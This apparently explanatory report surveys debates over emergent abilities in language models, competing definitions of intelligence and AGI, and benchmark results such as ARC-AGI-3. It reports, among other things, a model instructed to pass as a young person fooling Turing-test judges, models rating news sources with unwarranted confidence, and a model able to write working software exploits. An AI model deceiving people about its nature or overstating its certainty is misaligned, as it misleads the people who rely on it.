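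Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This fixes a fault in the old definition, which required smaller models to lack the ability. That stopped being true on MMLU when LLaMA-13B, a later model trained on more text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with less training compute. Like the old definition, the new one doesn't require the change to be sudden or unexpected. Loss also depends on how text is split into tokens and on which text the developers use, so the threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other companies' models. Du and colleagues add that nobody can be sure there are further thresholds at larger scales.

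Another group of researchers attributes many emergent abilities to in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt, which larger models do better. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they conclude that these abilities are therefore "not truly emergent". In-context learning may explain how a model does a new task, but this leaves open how in-context learning itself improves with scale and whether anyone could have predicted that improvement.

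### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Snell and colleagues had some success predicting emergent abilities, which counts against the claim that these abilities are unpredictable by nature. They worked on the hard case, in which every available model still does no better than chance on the task, so there is no upward trend to extend.

They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task brings the elbow forward, so that weaker models start to succeed. More examples bring it forward further. They fitted this shift with the formula

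E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples and E is the loss at which performance leaves chance. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Putting in the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains gives a prediction for a model without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. To make the prediction, they needed about a quarter of the first successful model's training compute for MMLU and the mathematics problems, and about half for the common-sense test and a grammar test. They also tried a hard programming test on which all three Llama 2 models scored under 0.2 percent. They predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with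 a likely range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no model of that size to check this against.

A fourfold lead is useful to a company planning its next experiment, but it is small compared with the hundredfold steps between early GPT releases. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's predictions across a thousandfold increase in computation, which covered only tasks that the smaller models could already do to some extent. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It may speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or bring out something the model had already learned.

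*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes progress since then. One method uses a model's loss on one collection of text to predict its loss on another, for models trained with up to about twenty times the compute. In a large experiment with 25 collections of training text, scores based on probabilities made several standard tests, including MMLU and two of programming, more than 80 percent predictable from runs that used 0.01 percent of the target model's compute. That experiment predicted which text would produce the better model, which is easier than predicting when a model will first do something no model has done. These results count against the view that abilities are unpredictable in principle, but they don't provide a list of what the next frontier model will be able to do, partly because someone has to think of an ability before testing for it.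 Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that developers might not know about an entire area of competence until a user happened to ask for it.

### What the word means in complexity science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that AI researchers use the word "emergence" without its original meaning. All three are affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. In that field, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a new and simpler description. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without tracking every molecule's position. They take Anderson to have meant this by "different". Schaeffer and colleagues instead read him as saying that new properties may be unpredictable even from exact knowledge of the parts.

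Krakauer argues that a sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluids count as emergent without one. A program that fails until its author writes the last line improves abruptly, but nobody would call the result emergent. Test scores therefore cannot establish whether an ability is emergent, and researchers have to look inside the network for the simpler organisation. Krakauer and colleagues find a possible example in a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to form an internal representation of the board without being made larger. They remain cautious about this example because a later study described what the network had learned as a large collection of rules of thumb.

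They also distinguish a crystal, whose electrical properties come from simple atoms interacting, from a system that absorbs knowledge from a complicated environment. Language models are the second kind of system. The more information about the world their training text contains, the less surprising it is that they can use it.

Krakauer and colleagues are right that a rising test score is not evidence of reorganisation inside a model. Wei and colleagues' definition is still legitimate, because they stated it clearly and sciences often give the same word different meanings. But "emergent" suggests to many readers that an ability assembled itself, while the definition requires only that larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it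 growing continuously. The answer depends on which meaning the writer intends.

### Sudden, unpredicted or not trained for

"Emergent" has at least three meanings. Writers use it for an ability that appeared suddenly as models grew, one that nobody predicted, or one that developers had not specifically trained for. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still defined the term by sudden appearance, though it noted the dispute. Other researchers call any skill emergent if it was not a training target, such as legal reasoning in a model trained to predict text. An ability can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. A company might deliberately train a model to write contracts and be surprised by how abruptly it succeeded, or watch a skill it had not trained for improve slowly over years.

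A case from April 2026 shows why the difference matters. Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and described the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports more strongly that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. The two claims differ because a programmer learns a good deal about security just by fixing bugs.

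Anthropic's report fits the third meaning, although outsiders can't verify its account of the training. Whether the ability was sudden is less clear. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, published by Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the ability a "step-change" over earlier models and say that Mythos Preview could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a step up, but in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Anyone who had followed that trend could have expected further progress, if not its exact size, and Anthropic's statement about training doesn't establish that the ability was unpredicted.

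If "emergent" means sudden, a current model's score of zero is little reassurance about the next model, which may do the task fairly well, especially if it is much larger and the test gives no credit for partial success. It makes sense to look for improvement with finer scores and more questions, although on some tasks even these measurements stay flat for a while.

If "emergent" means unpredicted, the reader should expect surprises and be less confident in any list of what the next model won't do. Whether an ability is emergent in this sense also depends on who was forecasting and what they had measured, so better methods could make the same ability predictable next year without changing the model.

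If "emergent" means not specifically trained for, the next model will probably have abilities its developer didn't aim for, most likely ones close to what the developer did train. A company that trains a model to write and debug software should test whether the model can also break into software, even if progress has been smooth. The Mythos case supports this meaning better than the other two, and this meaning gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in ability.

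## Is "intelligence" the right word for what these systems do?

Researchers can agree that a model has gained an ability and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well models solve problems unlike their training data. They also define "intelligence" differently, and a model can meet one definition but not another.

### What the word could mean

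The simplest view is that a system is intelligent if it does well at tasks for which people need intelligence. McCarthy held something like this view when he tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whoever or whatever does them. Choosing which tasks count is difficult. A pocket calculator does long division better than any person, but hardly anyone calls it intelligent. People who define intelligence by performance therefore usually require a system to do well at many kinds of task.

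Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put this idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each limited to 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

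Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits with a weight of 1/8 and a complex one of 10 bits with a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one would score about 0.113. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple one and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one would score about 0.101, so it would count as less intelligent despite doing far better at the harder task. In the full formula there are many more complex environments than simple ones, which partly makes up for their small weights.

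Nobody can calculate the result for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language. The formula doesn't account for how the agent acquired its skill, so an agent with the right answers built in scores as well as one that works them out.

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, made this last problem the centre of *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can buy skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice, so skill alone reveals little about the system that has it. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without the averaging and weighting in his full formula, the idea is:

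intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two players with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 10 games and the other after 10 million. By Chollet's definition, the quicker learner is far more intelligent, though a spectator watching them play now could not tell them apart.

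Other writers reserve the word "intelligence" for systems that understand, meaning that their words connect to things in the world. Someone who memorised a Hungarian phrasebook with the translations cut out might learn which sentence usually follows which, and even hold a short conversation, without knowing what any of it meant.

### The octopus and the parrot

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller, makes the best-known argument that text alone cannot produce understanding. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

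The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks B to build one, the octopus cannot do it, because it does not know what the words refer to. It can still send the kind of congratulations that B used to send, which may satisfy A because A supplies the meaning. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot offer anything useful.

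Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains expressions but not this link, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller's argument contains both a definition and a prediction that such a system will reveal its lack of understanding when a conversation turns to something practical and new. GPT-2 did produce nonsense when they gave it the bear message, but later models respond sensibly to such requests, so the prediction now looks wrong. One reason is that the octopus listened to only two people, while the models' training text includes many descriptions of bears, sticks and rope. The later models' success doesn't refute the definition. An octopus that had overheard enough to give good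 advice would still never have encountered a stick, and Bender and Koller could still deny that it knew what "stick" means.

A stronger reply is that few leading systems now learn from text alone, since developers also use pictures, sound and the results of running code. Bender and Koller argued that a model could not learn to execute Java programs just by reading them, but they conceded that unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input, would supply partial grounding. A model scored on whether its programs run has a much closer connection to what programs do. By the standard of the 2020 paper, then, current systems have some grounding in software, but their connection to bears is weaker because it consists of other people's pictures and descriptions.

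Bender returned to the theme in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Gebru and two other researchers. This was the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper is about other matters, including energy use and prejudices in training data too large for anyone to inspect, but the phrase "stochastic parrots" became more famous than the rest.

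"Stochastic parrot" is a fair description of Google's n-gram tables. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* mentions it as a dismissal of early large language models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded in December 2022 by posting that he was a stochastic parrot too, and so was the reader. His joke gives no reason to think people learn language that way. The claim behind the phrase can be tested, because a system that only recombined familiar sequences should fail on problems that are really new.

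In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that to make sense of language, people have to imagine a mind behind it and ask what that mind was trying to convey. They do this automatically, even when a machine produced the text. Joseph Weizenbaum discovered the effect in 1966 with ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could answer "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise that the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Bender thinks researchers may be making the same mistake when they take a language model's apparent successes as evidence of reasoning, since it may only be modelling which words follow which.

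People can imagine a mind behind an answer, which is a good reason to be suspicious of an impressive conversation. It is a weaker objection to tests that a program marks, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a game is won without relying on anyone's impression of the system.

### "Applied statistics" and SALAMI

Bender also argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, an objection that does not depend on what any one system can do. According to her, the term covers separate systems built for particular purposes, including programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and match photographs of faces. Grouping them together suggests a single flexible technology, and a fluent chatbot then makes unrelated products seem more credible, even ones that supposedly identify criminals from their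 faces.

She is right that "AI" covers many different systems, so a chess program's success is no evidence that a face-matching program works. But her claim that the systems are all built for particular purposes fits large-scale learning systems less well, since one model can now translate a letter, write a program and describe a photograph. Her argument gives buyers good reason to ask what a product labelled "AI" contains, but less reason to deny that some AI systems are general.

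Bender also rejects the concept of intelligence, which she traces to race science and to the belief that one number can represent a person's mental abilities. That history is a reason not to rank people by a single score, and Legg and Hutter's formula likewise reduces an agent to one. It is a weaker reason to avoid the word in ordinary use, where we can call someone intelligent about machines and foolish about money.

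Several critics have proposed replacements. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, reports that the science fiction writer Ted Chiang recommends "applied statistics" because it is less "sexy". Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former politician, coined SALAMI, which stands for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. He intended it partly as a test. Asking whether an artificial intelligence might develop emotions sounds reasonable, but asking the same about a SALAMI sounds absurd, so perhaps the term "artificial intelligence" is what makes the question seem plausible.

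The test proves little, because a silly name makes true statements sound absurd too. Although only the question about emotions is ridiculous, "A SALAMI found a security flaw in the operating system" sounds just as silly.

Gunkel objects that neither replacement fits symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. This matters only if the new name has to cover the whole field, since large-scale learning systems all learn from data. A more serious problem with calling those systems "applied statistics" is that the phrase also describes an opinion poll. It describes the method accurately but doesn't show what a system can do, just as calling a brain "applied chemistry" wouldn't show whether its owner could play the piano.

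Gunkel would go back to "cybernetics", the name McCarthy wanted to escape. He likes its standard example, the thermostat, because it controls temperature well without anyone having to ask whether it understands "hot" and "cold". The name would avoid arguments about machine minds, but it applies equally to a thermostat and a system that can write software, so it leaves out the difference people most want to know about.

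### Cultural and social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues offer a more developed alternative. They argue that treating the models as intelligent agents misunderstands what kind of thing they are. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that other people have accumulated.

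One view compares large models to market prices. The price of copper summarises what thousands of miners, builders and traders know and want. It leaves out nearly all the detail, but a manufacturer can act on it without understanding the copper trade. Large models likewise produce incomplete but useful summaries of a vast body of human writing and pictures. They can also rearrange that material, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's drafts.

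The comparison helps explain what talk of intelligence leaves out. Writers and publishers have always needed each other and quarrelled over money, and Farrell and colleagues expect the same conflict between people who produce information and companies that own models. They also expect models to be more accurate about what is common in their training data than about what is rare, which could make culture more uniform. Someone who thinks of a model as a clever individual is less likely to ask who gets paid or whose way of writing disappears.

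Cosma Shalizi (2025), a statistician and one of the four who wrote the *Science* article, says in a blog post that LLMs are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". But something that passes on culture can also be intelligent. A schoolteacher mostly passes on what other people discovered, and nobody concludes from this that she cannot think. Farrell and colleagues therefore need a separate reason to deny that LLMs are intelligent, and theirs is that people and other animals perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence arrives, and form new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do all this in principle, but they wrote in 2025 that existing systems were very far from it and that scaling would not change what large models are.

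That reason is partly a claim about performance, so later systems can provide evidence against it. Researchers now directly test systems' ability to build and revise a model of an unfamiliar world. The claim about goals has held up better. Farrell and Shalizi maintained their position in *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), which calls it a category error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

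### Judging by behaviour

The opposite case begins with how people judge one another. People infer that a colleague is intelligent from what she says and how she solves problems, without looking inside her head. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues apply the same standard to machines and answer yes.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence in their argument. At the lowest, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the next, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields. At the highest, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think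 frontier models have reached the first two levels and that requiring the third would be unfair, because few people reach it and we do not call the rest unintelligent.

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 supplies some of the evidence for the lowest level. In the usual modern version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young person, but only 36 percent of the time without that instruction. They picked ELIZA, a program then nearly sixty years old, 23 percent of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 21 percent. GPT-4o can write a working program and ELIZA cannot, so the test was evidently measuring something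 other than intelligence. Chollet told Communications of the ACM that the Turing test is about deceiving people, whereas a good test should have an exact goal and measure how close a system comes to it.

The *Nature* comment relies on more than that test, and its replies to familiar objections are more interesting. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces several of these replies. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models confidently state falsehoods by saying that people have false memories and do the same. They also reject the objection that models have no bodies, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They accept that current models do not form their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

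Philosophers on Daily Nous, a news site for their profession, thought parts of this argument were hasty. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of bias towards humans for mentioning what humans do with their bodies. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and goals of his own, so his case does not show that intelligence is possible without them. Elisa Freschi argued that models' errors are unlike human errors. This difference matters in practice because people know roughly which mistakes to expect from a tired accountant, but not yet from a model.

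The most important disagreement is about learning. Children learn words from few examples, while models need vast amounts of text. By a common rough estimate, a child has heard about 100 million words by early adolescence. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, more than 300,000 times as many. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is just as good a player as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but if Chollet is right about what intelligence is, the quicker learner is more intelligent, and the example assumes what it is supposed to prove. The word comparison is not entirely fair to the models, however, because a child also learns by seeing and touching, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution.

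### The look-up table

In Daily Nous, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin raises an old objection to any definition of intelligence based on behaviour. If a table listed a suitable reply to every possible conversation, a machine that only looked up the entries could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

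The usual response is that such a table could not exist. Even a table limited to 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary would need up to 10^400 entries, while the visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the table shows that good behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, even if no one could build it.

Maudlin is right about the logic, but the size of the lookup table matters to the evidence. If no table of complete answers could fit in a data centre, a machine that handles new problems well must be doing something other than looking up complete answers. Maudlin also says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

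His better point is about fairness. People who judge a colleague by her conversation already know that she has a human brain and learned to talk as they did. They also know that a model came about very differently, and he argues that taking this into account is proper reasoning, not prejudice. Someone who knows that a shop sells wax fruit should look more carefully at its apples, but may still find a real one. The comparison justifies further investigation, including of how the model works inside. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* comment, admits that researchers do not understand why their systems succeeded.

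In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Functionalism allows machines to be intelligent but does not require judging them by outputs alone. A functionalist can deny that the look-up table is intelligent because nothing inside it does what beliefs or reasoning do in a person. Behaviourism, the view that only outward behaviour counts, is a much stronger claim.

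Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus support the objection with experiments in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs of people from other photographs. The birds succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

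This finding is worrying for anyone who would use a model to check news. But it is also behavioural evidence, because the researchers discovered the difference by watching what the models did when evidence was poor. Checking only whether final answers match is therefore too crude a test, and better behavioural tests can reveal what is missing.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of it. Their argument is stronger, since many intelligent people have no measurable effect on productivity. The economic figures are still relevant to claims that the systems can do most human work, which some definitions of AGI require.

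### Chollet's definition on trial

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a test to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow, or to move the largest object to the edge. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving it requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet meant the design to keep prior knowledge and experience low for everyone, so that differences in skill reflect differences in efficiency.

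It took about five years for an AI system to score well on the first version. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent with limited computation and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much. OpenAI had included many of the public puzzles in o3's training, which is legitimate but increases the experience counted in Chollet's formula. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles within two attempts, but the released version of o3 scored 3.0 percent that May.

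ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a change from passive fluid intelligence to adapting on the fly. The system has to explore an unfamiliar game without instructions, infer its rules and goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The score depends partly on how many actions the system uses compared with human players, so stumbling on a solution after thousands of moves earns little. A person meeting such a game might press each key once, notice that one turns a block red, and guess that red blocks open doors.

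| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% (OpenAI's figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

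The ARC-AGI-2 figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, neither better than the best score at launch.

Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, one for each harness (the software that connects a model to the game). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness discards this reasoning, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past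 the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI's software let it keep its reasoning.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses, the software around the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits making the same comparison and gives 62.7 percent against 7.8 as the like-for-like one. The 99.9 percent is still a legitimate score, since people use these models with harnesses, and a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. It is the better guide to what a complete system can do, though the 62.7 percent is more useful for measuring progress between models.

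These results are strong evidence against the view that the systems can only recombine familiar text. Developers could not train on the semi-private games, and a program checked whether the model had won. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It also reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is close to building and revising models, which Farrell and colleagues considered far off in 2025.

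The test still measures only part of Chollet's definition. It counts the actions a system takes while learning a game, but not the trillions of tokens and unknown number of practice games that prepared it. A model trained on a million similar invented games would need few actions in a new one, but Chollet's formula would count those million games against it. Outsiders cannot make that calculation for Astra because they do not know what OpenAI trained it on. ARC Prize's leaderboard also measures efficiency by cost, which was about $26,000 for Astra's run with the standard harness, but that figure reflects computation rather than experience.

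The games are also more predictable than most of life. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own caution that they are closed and deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result. In an office, by contrast, colleagues change their minds and software updates overnight. In the same month as Astra's result, the best agents fully completed only about a fifth of the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

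### Objections that a score cannot answer

Even a perfect score on a perfect test of Chollet's definition of intelligence would not show that the definition is right. Chen and colleagues think a slow learner can be as intelligent as a quick one, so for them ARC measures something that intelligence doesn't require. Critics who think intelligence requires grounded understanding can accept every number in the table as evidence that Astra is very good at games, but not that it is intelligent.

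Both formulas also measure intelligence by degree, and neither sets a threshold above which a system counts as intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula would give even a thermostat a small positive score. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and think this does no harm because people recognise clear cases. That is enough to classify a person or a calculator, but it helps less with large-scale learning systems, which are unlike either and are the cases people argue about.

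A single score is particularly misleading for a system with uneven abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, discusses Susan Schneider's idea of "savant AI", which is superhuman at some things and far below people at others. Schneider uses the idea to question the assumption that AI advances in a line from narrow ability through human level to superintelligence. If she is right, whether a model has reached human level depends on which ability is being compared, much as the answer for a bat depends on whether we compare its hearing or its colour vision with ours.

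Higher scores bear on some of the objections to calling these systems intelligent. If models became better at withholding judgement when evidence is thin, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would lose one of their best examples. But Maudlin's objection concerns how the outputs are produced, which higher test scores don't show. Researchers can investigate that by looking inside the network, as they did with the small model trained on Othello moves.

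In its strict form, the octopus argument holds that no amount of success would show that a system trained on text alone understands anything. Even if everyone agreed that a model was intelligent, Farrell and colleagues could still ask who profits from it, and Bender could still object that the label hides the low-paid people who sort and rate the data. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) goes further. It disputes some details of the *Nature* argument but objects more to the question the argument addresses.

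### Willison's practical defence

Simon Willison avoids most of this argument by treating "AI" as a label. In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he agrees that the systems are not intelligent in the way humans are. He had been writing "LLM" in his headlines because he feared "AI" would make readers think of Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He stopped because most people did not know what "LLM" meant and he had to explain it at the start of every article. He also thought that debating what intelligence is would distract from concrete problems with the systems.

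Two days later Willison called the post clumsily written and directed readers to a follow-up. The original post's central argument is still sound, because "AI", like "pencil lead", can work as a label even if it describes the systems badly. People can work in AI or regulate it without deciding whether any machine is intelligent.

Critics answer that sellers do not use the word neutrally. Willison quotes the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who says that marketers and executives choose "AI" because the term confuses the public. Willison accepts that people cause harm when they let a program make important decisions because they believe it is trustworthy and intelligent. He doubts that refusing to say "AI" will stop them, and recommends explaining what the systems can and cannot do instead.

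His proposed explanation has held up less well than his defence of the label. He suggested telling people that ChatGPT "isn't AGI", and in January 2024 he did not think the accuracy of that statement was "even up for debate". Two years later, Chen and colleagues disputed that claim in *Nature*.

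## What do "AGI" and "super intelligence" mean now that companies and governments use them?

Willison's advice to tell people that ChatGPT "isn't AGI" would work better if people agreed on what artificial general intelligence is. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. It spread in the 2000s, after Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who was putting together a book about machines with a wide range of abilities. They wanted to distinguish such machines from "narrow" programs such as Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and they didn't need an exact threshold to do that. The threshold became more important once companies made AGI their stated purpose and put the term into contracts.

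### Where to set the bar for AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition avoids arguments about whether machines understand, but it leaves open how to measure "most". Suppose desk work takes up 60 percent of the hours in some economy and earns 45 percent of the wages. A system that outperformed people at all desk work and nothing else would qualify if "most" refers to hours, but not if it refers to wages. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work such as plumbing, which a system without a body cannot do.

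In August 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because people were using several definitions. He said that one of them, a system that does a significant amount of the world's work, is unstable because the nature of work keeps changing. For example, machines already do most of what a farmer in 1800 would have counted as work.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They rated a system as "emerging" if it is roughly level with an unskilled person, "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. They rated narrow and general systems separately. They classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and superhuman.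 They classed ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", because it was competent at writing short essays but worse at most other things.

Morris and colleagues thought that "competent AGI" was closest to what people had usually meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached it. Their ratings are out of date, but the scale is still useful because two people who disagree about whether a model is AGI may have different levels in mind. They did not supply the tests, so anyone rating a new model still has to decide which tasks to include, which is much the same problem as in OpenAI's charter.

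*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and provides tests for it. The tests cover ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted the kinds of task that psychologists set for people.

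| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it does not retain what it works out in one conversation for the next. Developers can hide this by giving the model very long inputs or letting it search through notes. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds compensate for a missing ability, much as a person with amnesia might rely on a diary.

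Adding up the points makes it look as though strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90 percent, though it could not learn a job over several weeks as a new employee does. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Using each model's lowest score instead of the sum would have given both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero and hidden a great deal of progress.

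The choice of ten equal parts is also open to question. The theory describes how people differ, and abilities that almost everyone has do little to explain those differences. The same list may not be a sensible way to divide up a machine's abilities. Still, this definition is much easier to apply than OpenAI's, and it shows where a model falls short. The scores are more than a year old and may not describe current models.

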